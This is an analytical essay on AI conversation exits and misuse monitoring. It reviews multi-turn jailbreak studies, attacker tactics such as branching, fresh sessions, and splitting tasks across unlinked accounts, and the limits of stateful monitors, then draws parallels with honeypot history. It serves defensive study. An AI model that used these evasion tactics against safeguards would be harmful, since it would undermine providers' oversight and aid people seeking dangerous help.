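In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a multi-turn attack make it work. They rebuilt five attacks from interchangeable parts, including one that writes the messages, one that rewords a failed message, and a control policy that decides when to continue, retry or start again. They ran the attacks on 159 harmful tasks with two budgets. The larger budget followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model. The smaller one allowed ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts.

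The smaller budget resembles the limit an attacker would face if a model ended the conversation and the provider then blocked a new one. The GPT-5 results show how much the five attacks would differ in effectiveness under that limit.

| Attack | Success with up to 50 exchanges | Success with up to 10 exchanges and no restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% |
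| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% |

Chain of Attack, XTeaming and ActorBreaker depended heavily on being able to backtrack or restart with a new plan. Crescendo did just as well without this ability, so its success seems to come from what happens within a single conversation.

The ranking in the table is unreliable because each attack's success rate comes from its own judge, the program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, Foot-In-The-Door's success rate with the larger budget fell from 71.1% to 12.0%, and Chain of Attack's fell from 81.1% to 20.8%. With three judges and the smaller budget, Crescendo was the strongest attack on three of the four target models. On the fourth, GPT-5, its success rate of 18.3% was second to XTeaming's 25.2%.

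Message quality affected success the most, while rewording and the control policy had more moderate effects. In both of the strongest attacks, Crescendo and XTeaming, each new message is written in response to the model's last reply, which may be why they work well on a small budget. This again suggests the conversation itself is useful to a skilled attacker. But Crescendo also gained from repetition. When the researchers combined its messages with XTeaming's rewording and control policy, its success rate rose over the first few complete runs.

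Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks only with one another. Their results show how much an attacker can lose without restarts and long searches, but not how a ten-message conversation compares with ten single messages, each sent in a new session.

A long conversation can also go badly for the attacker. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran 15 automated conversations of up to ten rounds against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four attacks succeeded, three on the first message and one on the second. In the conversations that failed, the models' replies varied at first but tended to settle into refusals by rounds six to ten. This was a small pilot, and Owiredu-Ashley had trained the attacking model only on single messages, so a better attacker might have had more success in the later rounds. Still, a request seems less likely to succeed after a long run of refusals.

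### What an exit interrupts

These studies suggest that both explanations are partly right. Some attacks work much better with more context, and almost all are more likely to succeed with more tries. Ending a conversation affects attackers who build up gradually very differently from those who keep retrying.

In a gradual attack, the opening messages may look like ordinary curiosity. The useful part for a defender is where the model's answers turn from harmless to harmful, because it shows which steps worked. If the model ends the conversation before then, it stops that attempt, but the provider's log contains only innocent-looking questions. A classifier trained on those questions might flag many legitimate users and still miss the attack.

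When an attacker relies on repetition, ending conversations only slightly hinders the attacker and the provider's monitoring. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of success and the model closes every conversation after six messages. An attacker who plans to send 90 messages now needs 15 conversations instead of one, but still has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. The provider still records every message, though the record is split across 15 conversations.

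Claude probably ends conversations mostly with repetitive attackers. It leaves only after several attempts at redirection have failed, and a skilful gradual attack may never trigger those attempts. The automated version of Crescendo deletes each refused message from the conversation before trying another, so refusals don't build up in the target model's context. A model in Claude's position would have little reason to end such a conversation. Exits therefore seldom deprive defenders of the most informative turns, but only because they seldom interrupt the gradual attacks that contain those turns.

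A model that ended a conversation at the first sign of drift towards something harmful would stop more of the attacks that build gradually, but it would have the same drawbacks as Bing Chat's early exits.

### Branches and fresh sessions

After Claude ends a chat, the user can edit an earlier message to create a branch, which keeps the context before that message, or start a new chat, which loses it. An attacker who spent eight messages setting up an attack, then made a mistake in the ninth that led Claude to end the chat, can edit the ninth and keep the first eight.

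In the Llama 2 experiment, losing only the first message made the final request far less likely to succeed, which suggests how much a long attack can depend on earlier context. An attack that makes a separate attempt with each message doesn't need that context, so a fresh session works as well as a branch.

An attacker in a fresh session can also send the opening again. When Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo by hand, they usually edited and resubmitted any question a model refused, and they started over where the chat product had no editing feature. They allowed themselves at most four attempts per task and still succeeded on nearly every task with every system they tried. Restarting seems to slow a patient attacker somewhat without changing the likely result. The attacker may not need to replay every turn, since *M2S* (2025) reports that multi-turn attacks often worked as well or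 better when condensed into a single message.

Russinovich and Salem note in *Crescendo* (2025) that their attack doesn't work on systems that keep no conversation history. A provider can't realistically remove the history from ordinary chats, but it could disable editing in chats that the model has closed. A gradual attacker would then have to rebuild the context from the beginning, though the change would barely affect an attacker who keeps starting new chats. It would also hurt people whose long conversations Claude had ended by mistake.

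Both ways of returning can also remove earlier refusals from the conversation. A new session contains none of them, and a branch omits any that came after the edited message. The *ADVERSA* pilot suggests that models become firmer as refusals accumulate. If so, closing a conversation and offering a new one may help some attackers who would otherwise have kept arguing without success.

### What users do after a refusal

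All of these attacks came from researchers and their programs. There is little evidence about real users, and the most useful study concerns refusals rather than closed chats. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, analysed conversations with 15 models, taken from the public collections WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Because a model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer nearly the same request in another, partly by chance, Kireyev could compare similar risky requests to test whether a refusal made the user less likely to send another message.

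Thirteen groups of conversations, each from one model and one source, had enough data to estimate precisely how a refusal affected the chance of another message from the user. A refusal lowered that chance by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven groups and had no clear effect in the other six. The effect depended on the users as well as the model. For the same version of GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample that Kireyev had selected for risky requests.

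Kireyev's counts imply that only about one in seven people sent another message in the same conversation after the model refused their opening request. Of the follow-up messages that contained text, 58% retried or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% used jailbreak-style tactics. After the model had answered a request, only 6.5% of follow-ups used such tactics. Complaints seem to be less common than retries. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which drew on the same two collections, reports that users generally gave feedback on poor answers rather than on refusals.

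A first refusal therefore ends most of these conversations, without the model having to close the chat. Most of the people who continue are pressing for what the model refused, so closing chats only after several refusals would mainly affect them. Since a refusal didn't stop them, they are more likely to start a new chat when the model closes the old one.

In one group of GPT-3.5 conversations, some users kept trying after a refusal. Refusals appeared to raise the chance of another message by 8 percentage points, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect or a fall. Of the follow-ups with text, 78% retried or escalated the request. Empty messages made up 41% of all follow-ups and made the model respond again. In a spot check, it often then produced what it had just refused. These users were manually seeking more than one answer to the same request, much as Nguyen and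 colleagues did when they collected 100 answers per request.

The logs also contain signs that people return in new conversations. For one test, Kireyev paired each refused request with a very similar one that the same model had answered. In the three largest groups of risky WildChat conversations, both requests came from the same internet address in 77% to 84% of pairs. In one pair, someone submitted the same jailbreak twice in a month, abandoned the conversation in which the model refused and continued the one in which it complied.

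These percentages don't measure how often refused users come back. Matching nearly identical requests over-represents people who repeat themselves, and Kireyev does not report which conversation in each pair came first. An internet address may also belong to several people. But the pairs show that some users submit the same request in more than one conversation, even when no model has ended their chat. They also complicate the finding that most users leave after a refusal, because Kireyev's measure counts a user who opens a new chat as having left.

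The WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and come from free services that attracted many enthusiasts and testers. Users of a paid product may behave differently, especially if they risk losing an account. Users in these logs could also still reply after every refusal, so the logs can't show what people do once a model has closed the chat.

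## Following one attacker across sessions and accounts

An attacker who starts a new chat after Claude closes the old one is normally still logged in to the same account. The provider has two records with the same user ID, so a program can put them in order and analyse them as a single attempt. Recognising that two sessions or accounts belong to the same attacker is called linkage, and moving to a new chat hurts monitoring only if the provider fails at it.

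Providers can fail to follow an attacker across conversations even when the link between them is obvious. Isak and Dressman (2026) point out in *Magnet* that many common misuse detection systems assume a harmful request will be visible within one conversation. A shared user ID doesn't help a monitor that reads each conversation separately.

### One account, linked accounts and unlinked accounts

Considering only how easily an attacker's sessions can be linked, ending a conversation is safer than banning the account, because sessions are easiest to link when they are all on one account. An attacker whose conversation is ended can keep using the same account, while a banned attacker who wants to continue has to use another.

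Attackers who use several accounts often leave observable links between them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to the company, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and trained their own models on its answers. Many of the prompts could have passed as ordinary work. Anthropic connected the accounts through evidence such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing, IP addresses and request metadata, and it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. One person with two accounts would leave far less evidence to match than these campaigns did, with thousands of accounts averaging nearly 700 exchanges each.

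Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a monitor cannot tell one coalition from several independent users when the accounts share no observable link.

A provider can also fail to link two accounts that belong to the same person. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, eight months later. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company had a system for detecting banned users who open new accounts. But OpenAI found this person's second account only after the person's name became public. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI has said that the person kept talking to ChatGPT through that account. OpenAI was able to find the account from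 a name, so the account probably held something that identified its owner, but O'Leary didn't say in the letter what information the detection system compared.

### Harm that no single conversation contains

Linking an attacker's sessions and accounts matters most against decomposition, where the attacker splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used a language model at each stage of recruitment. Asking for a cover letter or for help with an interview question is normal, so the fraud was visible only to someone who could see many of the requests together.

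Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, cite a more serious case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets and divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

When an attacker splits an attack well across conversations, no single conversation contains the evidence, so a better classifier for single conversations can't detect it. For the same reason, the model has little reason to refuse, let alone to end the conversation. Letting models end conversations therefore neither stops such an attack nor shortens the record of it.

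An exit might still push some attackers towards this method by teaching them to spread their work over many short chats. Isak and Dressman measured how much that could help. They took two harmful tasks, making a phishing kit and making an incendiary weapon, and had experts split each one into parts. They then delivered the same parts in three ways to nine models, with 20 runs of each combination, or 1,080 runs in all. An attack succeeded if the combined output met at least half of the items on a checklist.

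Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the attacker put the whole task in one message, 26% when they sent the parts one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when they used a separate session for each part. Refusals made up a smaller share of failed attacks with separate sessions, which suggests that the models had been recognising the overall aim when more of the task was visible. Splitting up the task made no meaningful difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

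The rise from 26% to 37.4% is a reason to worry about displacement, but it applies only to attackers who reorganise their task. Someone who opens a new chat and repeats the refused request gets another attempt without hiding anything. The figures also come from two tasks, and Isak and Dressman acknowledge that the half-completed threshold is arbitrary.

### Joining up one user's requests

The benchmark by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tests both the attack and the defence. Their attacker has a weak model that will answer anything and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model divides the task and combines the results, while the strong model answers the parts. The defender sees the questions that reach the strong model and can trace them to a stable account. The researchers define the attacker's gain, or uplift, on a set of tasks T as

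Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r is the share of tasks completed correctly, with the strong model's help in the first term and by the weak model alone in the second.

To measure uplift, the researchers needed questions that weak models get wrong, safety-trained models refuse, and strong models without safety training can answer. Few questions meet all three conditions. The researchers generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 multiple-choice questions on biology, plus some on cybersecurity.

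When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly, because it nearly always refused. The best of four jailbreaks reached 18.7%, and an improved form of decomposition reached 50.6%. Some of that 50.6% is luck, since the weak model alone scores close to chance. Decomposition had no advantage on models easier to jailbreak, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Detectors that judged one prompt at a time did poorly. The researchers measured them by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on decomposed ones. Training it on examples of each type raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

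The researchers then tried judging users instead of individual prompts. From each user's history of 10 to 400 prompts, they kept up to 30 that the filter scored as most suspicious and gave them to a classifier together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the smaller, retrained Llama Guard. False positives rose sharply for every classifier when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's history.

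Stateful monitoring judges a request together with earlier traffic from other sessions or accounts. Ending a conversation should barely affect it, because the buffer of earlier traffic is tied to the user and remains when a chat closes.

Isak and Dressman's own detector, Magnet, also works by user ID, but it tracks what the user has obtained. Experts first list the components that each type of attack requires. A language model then checks the AI's output in each session against the list and records a 1 for each component it finds and a 0 for the rest. Magnet combines these records so that a component found in any session stays on the user's total:

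V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Suppose an attack needs four components. One session supplies the first, recorded as (1, 0, 0, 0), and another session a week later supplies the last two, recorded as (0, 0, 1, 1). The user's total is (1, 0, 1, 1), or three of the four components. Magnet flags the user if that share meets a threshold the provider chooses.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One evaluated each session separately. The other, a "compression detector", selected the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and evaluated them together. In the table, precision is the share of flags that were correct, recall is the share of attacks caught, and F1 combines the two. Magnet's precision can be calculated from its other figures.

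| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compression | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | About 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions. Magnet's particular method added only three points of recall over the compression detector. In a separate test with heavily repeated messages, Magnet's recall stayed between 62% and 73%, while the compression detector's varied from 43% to 71%.

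Magnet's precision would be much lower on a real service, where attackers are rare. Assuming half of the test scenarios were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, with one attacker per thousand users, only about one flag in fifty would be correct. Magnet can't detect an attack whose components nobody has listed. Isak and Dressman left attackers who use several accounts to future work.

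### Connecting requests from different accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that compares requests from every account as they arrive. To test it, they created AI agents that divided difficult security exercises among separate accounts. A standard monitor, which reads one context at a time, caught these agents only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack. For each new request, the stateful monitor works as follows:

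1. A standard monitor reads the request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It compares this with the centre of each existing cluster of conversations, and assigns the request to the closest. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
3. Each cluster has a buffer of earlier suspicious contexts, which may come from many accounts. The system adds the new context, removes duplicates and ranks the contents by suspicion.
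4. If the request's own score is high, or the buffer holds enough evidence from other sessions, the system sends the request and the most suspicious related contexts to a language model. This cross-context judge allows or refuses the request. All other requests go through without it.

In symbols, if e is the new embedding and c_j is the centre of cluster j, the system chooses

j* = argmax_j ⟨e, c_j⟩

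and opens a new cluster if the similarity ⟨e, c_j*⟩ is below a set threshold. A buffer has enough evidence when its k highest scores add up to more than a second threshold and at least k earlier contexts are individually suspicious enough. Suppose k is 3 and the required total is 1.5. Three similar requests from three accounts, with scores of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, total 1.65 and go to the judge, although none of them might have attracted attention alone.

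Comparing a request with cluster centres takes far less computation than comparing it with every stored conversation. The compute-heavy judge runs so rarely that about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

The researchers hid their attacks among harmless conversations from coding agents and web chats, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The table shows the share of attack campaigns each monitor caught and the share of harmless conversations in which it refused something.

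| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times | Standard, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |

A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests. This generous rule probably explains why the standard monitor does much better here than in the earlier comparison.

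The stateful monitor also detected attackers sooner. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before detection at the 99th percentile under its more sensitive setting, compared with 37.2 under a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. An attacker could still do real damage in 25 steps, although most campaigns would have ended earlier.

More background traffic makes detection harder. To catch about 85% of campaigns, the stateful monitor had to disturb roughly 3% of harmless conversations at 10 times the traffic and 4.30% at 100 times. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage over the standard one narrows as traffic grows, but readers can't check this from the table because its rows use different false-positive rates. On a large service, harmful conversations are presumably much rarer than one in a hundred, so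 these results may be optimistic.

Sun and colleagues tested an adapted version of this monitor on accounts with no observable link. They required each defence to block no more than 1% of harmless requests for the same kinds of help that the attacks sought. At a setting that met this limit, the monitor stopped none of the attacks. It seems to be of little use unless a coalition's requests resemble one another more than they resemble ordinary traffic.

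Many attackers' sessions do resemble one another in that way. Over two months, six people who knew fully how the monitor worked attacked successive versions of it in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. The researchers had designed the monitor for divided tasks but found that it also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attempt in new sessions and under new IDs.

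In this exercise, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate was higher between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens than in the first 2,000, but it did not rise further after that. If this holds more widely, closing a long hostile chat would deprive such a monitor of very little information, and an attacker who returned in a new session would add to the related activity it can use. However, the evidence comes from six testers and one monitor, and nobody assigned conversations to be short or long, so the long ones may have differed in other ways.

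### Flagging misuse at the right moment

Even a monitor that can see a whole attack may flag it at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. In its decomposition tests, all the parts of a task appear in one conversation. The benchmark therefore indicates how well monitors perform once an attacker's conversations have been linked, but it doesn't test the linking itself.

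These monitors perform well at separating harmful transcripts from harmless ones. One monitor that read the conversation so far and judged the AI agent's latest action had an AUC of 0.95. It caught 94% of the harmful decomposition transcripts while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. A 10% limit is very loose for a large service, because it allows up to a million false flags for every ten million harmless conversations.

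The monitors were much worse at timing their flags. Pramod and colleagues counted a monitor as on time only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. The same monitor was on time in 43% of harmful transcripts, and the best one in 50%. Most of the other flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. An early flag is a problem if it interrupts the user, but it may be welcome if it only leads the provider to watch more closely.

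Pramod and colleagues also made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these. The researchers count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful, and a provider that blocked users over them would interrupt many conversations that the model had already handled safely. But someone tracking a persistent attacker needs a record of refused attempts, which a monitor could keep without acting against the user.

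### What linkage costs ordinary users

A monitor that judges one request at a time can discard each request afterwards, but linking requests across sessions and accounts requires the provider to keep some record of what people asked, as Anthropic does by default for its most capable models. Most of those people have done nothing wrong. Magnet could in principle reduce the intrusion, because a provider could keep the list of components and delete the conversations. But a reviewer would then have no conversation to check before acting on a flag.

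When a provider monitors across accounts, strangers' behaviour can also affect how it treats someone. A security student may ask the same questions as an attacker and end up in the same cluster, where the judge reads their requests together. The least sensitive setting in the table affected 1.47% of harmless conversations, which would be 147,000 a day on a service with ten million daily conversations.

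Sun and colleagues show that wrongly grouping different people's requests can lead a monitor to block many harmless ones. They gave one monitor exact knowledge of what each request could contribute to an attack and had it combine everyone's requests in a single record. To stop every attack, it had to block about 22% of the harmless requests for the same kinds of help. A hypothetical monitor that also knew which answers reached the same party would stop every attack without blocking anyone else.

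Grouping by account can also produce errors, for example when a family or small office shares a login. Stricter checks on identity or payment details could make linkage more reliable, and Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that providers may want to adopt them. Sun and colleagues note that strong identity checks reduce access and privacy. The people affected would include those who lack the right documents and those with good reasons to remain anonymous.

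### An exit as a marker

None of these monitors uses a model's decision to end a conversation as a signal. But each exit is tied to a time and an account, and under Claude's rules it usually means that the user continued after several refusals and a warning. If the same account opens a new chat a minute later, a monitor could review the new messages together with the closed conversation.

Each of the stateful monitors could use such a marker. A monitor that keeps a buffer for each user could reserve space for the closed conversation, so that later harmless traffic doesn't displace it. The cross-account monitor could raise the suspicion score of the stored context, so that similar requests from other accounts reach the judge sooner. Magnet might gain the most, because it records only what a user has obtained. If the model refused all of a user's requests, that user's record is empty, however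 long they tried. Isak and Dressman recommend keeping intent and capability as separate signals, and an exit would be evidence of intent.

A marker would do little against decomposition, because the model rarely has a reason to end those conversations. It also can't link accounts that have nothing observable in common. Even if an attacker stays on one account, the marker may add little if the monitor has already given the closed chat a high score, which seems likely after a series of refusals.

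Some markers would also be attached to people who aren't attackers, because models sometimes leave harmless conversations. A person whose chat Claude closed by mistake shouldn't find the next one harder to use. A marker should therefore prompt the monitor to look more closely at later sessions, but it shouldn't be a reason to refuse anything, and it should expire.

No published study appears to have tested whether exits help a monitor follow one attacker across sessions and accounts. The two-month exercise by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues produced data suitable for part of such a test. Researchers could ask a model where it would have left each of the 2,985 sessions, cut the record at that point and add a marker for the exit. They could then test whether the monitor catches the next session under the same user ID sooner than it does with the full record and no marker.

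## What honeypots show about keeping intruders engaged

Defenders of computer networks have long had to choose between throwing an intruder out and letting the intruder carry on while they watch. They have tried both, and have run randomised experiments on intruders' behaviour. Much of what they know comes from honeypots, which are decoy systems they set up for attackers to break into.

### How a honeypot works

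A honeypot has no legitimate users, so its owner can treat nearly every visit as suspicious. An AI provider has a harder time spotting attackers because their messages arrive among millions of ordinary ones.

Honeypots differ in how much they let an intruder do, as Vetterl (2020) explains in *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things*. A low-interaction honeypot may be a short script that records login attempts or imitates one network service. It is easy to run and fairly safe, but it captures little of what an intruder would do next. A high-interaction honeypot gives the intruder full access to a real system. It can capture a whole attack, but the owner has to watch it closely in case the intruder uses it to send spam, spread malware or attack someone else. Many honeypots fall in between, such as Cowrie, which imitates a command line. In January 2018 it partly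 supported 34 commands, because its developers add only those that attackers use.

Defenders usually measure how long intruders stay, which commands they type, and which tools they download or leave behind. Time is the weakest of these measures. In one of Vetterl's experiments, about a quarter of connections lasted about 22 hours or more, and many probably ended only because of an automatic time limit. Defenders can learn more about what an intruder wanted from the commands and tools, and they can use a captured tool to protect other machines.

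Keeping an intruder engaged also depends on the intruder not recognising the decoy. Vetterl and a colleague found 7,605 honeypots on the internet by looking for small differences in how they answered the first one or two messages of a connection. An attacker with the same method could leave before the honeypot had recorded anything useful.

### Cheswick and Berferd

In 1990, Bill Cheswick of AT&T Bell Laboratories set up fake services on the company's internet gateway to record every attempt to break in, so he could learn how often people tried. He also planted a false password file. Anyone who cracked its passwords would get the phrase "why are you wasting your time". Cheswick's paper *An Evening with Berferd* (1992) describes his most persistent attacker, who arrived in January 1991.

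The visitor, who was using a stolen account at Stanford University, tried an old security hole in the gateway's mail software and asked for the password file. Cheswick mailed him the false one. The visitor returned five days later and tried to create an account for himself on the gateway.

Cheswick didn't want to give the intruder a real account, so he imitated the computer by hand. He read each command as it came in and worked out what a slow, badly run machine would have done with it. He made up rules as he went, for example that the machine never reported errors and could take hours to deliver mail. He called him Berferd, after one of the fake accounts.

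After midnight, Cheswick grew tired and took the gateway down, blaming disk errors. Half an hour later, he decided Berferd wasn't worth delaying a night's mail and brought the gateway back up. At 1:55 a.m., Berferd sent a command to delete every file on the machine, and he sent it again several times the next morning. The gateway had never run any of his commands, but Cheswick faked a disk crash so that this one would seem to have worked. Berferd kept coming back over the next week or so, even while Cheswick was at a conference and answering him only about twice a day.

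Cheswick and his colleagues then built the Jail, a closed-off area of a real system. They filled it with tempting files, removed the programs that would have revealed the deception, and logged everything that went in or out. Berferd found it and seemed to accept its oddities.

The logs showed which security holes he relied on, and that he was looking for military targets and for new machines he could use to disguise his connections. Cheswick eventually learned to recognise him by his typing speed and errors, and by the commands he used to look around. Recognising an intruder this way requires no account name or address, but it probably takes a lot of observation.

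Cheswick had also hoped that keeping Berferd busy would give Stanford time to trace him. The trace took weeks and led to the Netherlands, where the phone company refused to continue it because hacking was legal there and no treaty applied. Wietse Venema of Eindhoven University instead identified him by tracking down a group of Dutch hackers.

On 1 May 1991, Berferd returned to the Jail and used it to try to break into about a hundred other sites. None of these attempts succeeded, but only three sites noticed them. When their security officers called, Cheswick argued that they were better off with a log of the attack than with guesses, and they asked him to keep the Jail open. He closed it on 3 May at the request of his management, whose reasons he doesn't give. Berferd tried to reach it a few more times and then went away. Cheswick last heard of him operating from a computer in Sweden.

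Cheswick had wanted Berferd to spend more time on the attack than he spent on the deception, but he admitted that Berferd won that contest in the long run. He found the Jail educational but "not worth the effort", because it was too hard to get right and never quite secure. He recommended using a throwaway machine with real security holes and a second computer to record its traffic. His colleague Steve Bellovin built such a machine, but it never attracted anyone interesting.

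An AI provider avoids most of this work because a model that refuses a request doesn't have to pretend to be anything else, and the provider's software keeps the log. Stanford's experience with Berferd applies better to AI providers. Staff there became good at stopping him within minutes of his logging in to a new machine, but he still used Stanford as a base for many months, and the defenders there collected tens of megabytes of logs on him. Cutting him off repeatedly didn't drive him away or prevent the defenders from keeping a record, though he was only one attacker, and an unusually patient one.

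### When watching becomes a liability

Delayed containment means leaving an intruder's access in place for a while to gather evidence. In its August 2012 incident-handling guide (Special Publication 800-61, revision 2), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called this strategy dangerous because the intruder might gain more access or compromise other systems in the meantime. NIST also warned that an organisation that knowingly lets a break-in continue may be liable if the attacker uses its system against someone else. It allowed for redirecting the attacker to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, but advised response teams to consult their legal department first.

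*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that guide in April 2025 as Revision 3. NIST explained that the details of incident response now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for a single fixed document. Revision 3 therefore concentrates on managing risk in general, and NIST directs readers to online resources for the rest. This change in scope does not imply approval for leaving intruders in place.

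Berferd's last visit shows the risk of keeping an intruder engaged. The Jail protected AT&T's files but gave him another place from which to attack about a hundred other organisations.

A hostile chat is usually less dangerous to leave open than a compromised system, because the user gains nothing and can't harm anyone else through the model as long as it keeps refusing. The case for watching weakens with each further attempt that might succeed, and it is weakest when the model can act as well as write. For example, the attackers who directed Claude Code at about thirty targets were using working sessions against other people's systems. Leaving such a session open to gather evidence would be what NIST calls delayed containment, and the same objections would apply.

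Recent British trials suggest that organisations also find it hard to tell whether deception is working. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre ran a pilot with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers of deception tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, the centre found that outcome measures take work to develop, and that without good data and context the tools can produce noise instead of insight. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and 'cyber deception' tactics* reported positive results so far, but also a warning that the tools could create a false sense of security.

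### The Maryland warning banners

Cheswick followed one intruder and had no comparison group. Researchers at the University of Maryland ran randomised trials on hundreds of decoy computers to test whether a warning changes what intruders do. Each decoy rejected login attempts until an intruder had made a preset number of guesses, then let them in. Some decoys displayed a warning banner at every login and others didn't. The intruder could return to the same machine for 30 days.

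In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) used a long legal notice that prohibited unauthorised use, threatened penalties and told intruders that the university was recording them. In *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) used two sentences about continuous surveillance. Vetterl later repeated the first trial on the same university's network and added a third group of machines, which displayed Latin filler text of the same length as the legal notice.

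| Trial | Decoy computers | Recorded sessions | Leaving at once | Length of sessions | Repeat visits | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long notice, 2011 and 2011–12 | 86 and 502 | 1,058 and 3,768 | No effect | Shorter | No effect | No overall effect on the commands studied in 2011–12 |
| Short notice, 2013 | 660 | 2,942 | Not tested | Not tested | No effect | No overall effect on the first visit |
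| Repeat with filler text, 2018–19 | 410 | 3,795 | No effect | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The figure of 1,058 sessions comes from the abstract by Maimon and colleagues. Vetterl and CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's review of crime-prevention programmes, both give 971 for the same experiment.

None of the trials found that a warning reduced return visits. In the 2013 trial, computers averaged 4.48 visits with the banner and 4.44 without it, according to START's *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers' Active Engagement* (2015), a summary from the research consortium behind the study.

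The evidence that warnings make intruders more cautious is weaker than that title suggests. Among intruders who stayed for at least 50 seconds on their first visit, those who saw the banner were 8% less likely to enter commands. Among those who entered no commands on the first visit, 38% of those with the banner entered some on the second, compared with 47% of those without it. But the banner could have influenced who stayed for 50 seconds or who typed nothing the first time, so the intruders in these subgroups may have differed in other ways, even though the researchers assigned the banners at random. Among intruders who typed commands on the first visit, slightly more of those with the banner did so again (67% against 63%).

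Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, reported a similar partial effect. Intruders without administrator rights explored the system and changed file permissions less often when they saw the warning banner, but CrimeSolutions lists no significant effect for intruders as a whole. The dates and the 502 machines match the second experiment by Maimon and colleagues, so this is probably further analysis of that trial rather than independent support. CrimeSolutions rates warning banners "Ineffective" overall but notes their small effect on session length.

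### Whether anyone read the warning

The trials disagree about how long intruders stayed. The researchers measured this with a hazard ratio, HR, which compares how quickly sessions end with and without a banner:

h_banner(t) = HR × h_plain(t)

Here h(t) is the rate at which sessions still open at time t end. A ratio of 1 means the banner makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means sessions with a banner end at twice the rate of those without one. Maimon and colleagues found a ratio above 2 for each computer's first visit and about 1.29 for all visits. Vetterl found 1.16 and 1.38, neither of which was statistically significant.

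Vetterl concludes that warnings have no deterrent effect, but the result for first visits supports this better than the result for all visits. The p-value for first visits implies a 95% range of about 0.9 to 1.5, which rules out the doubling in the original study. For all visits, the range is about 0.8 to 2.4, so the replication can't rule out the original study's 29%, and its own estimate is higher.

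The filler text had a ratio of 1.50 for all visits, which was higher than the real warning's ratio but also not significant. If on-screen text does shorten sessions, the effect doesn't seem to depend on what the text means.

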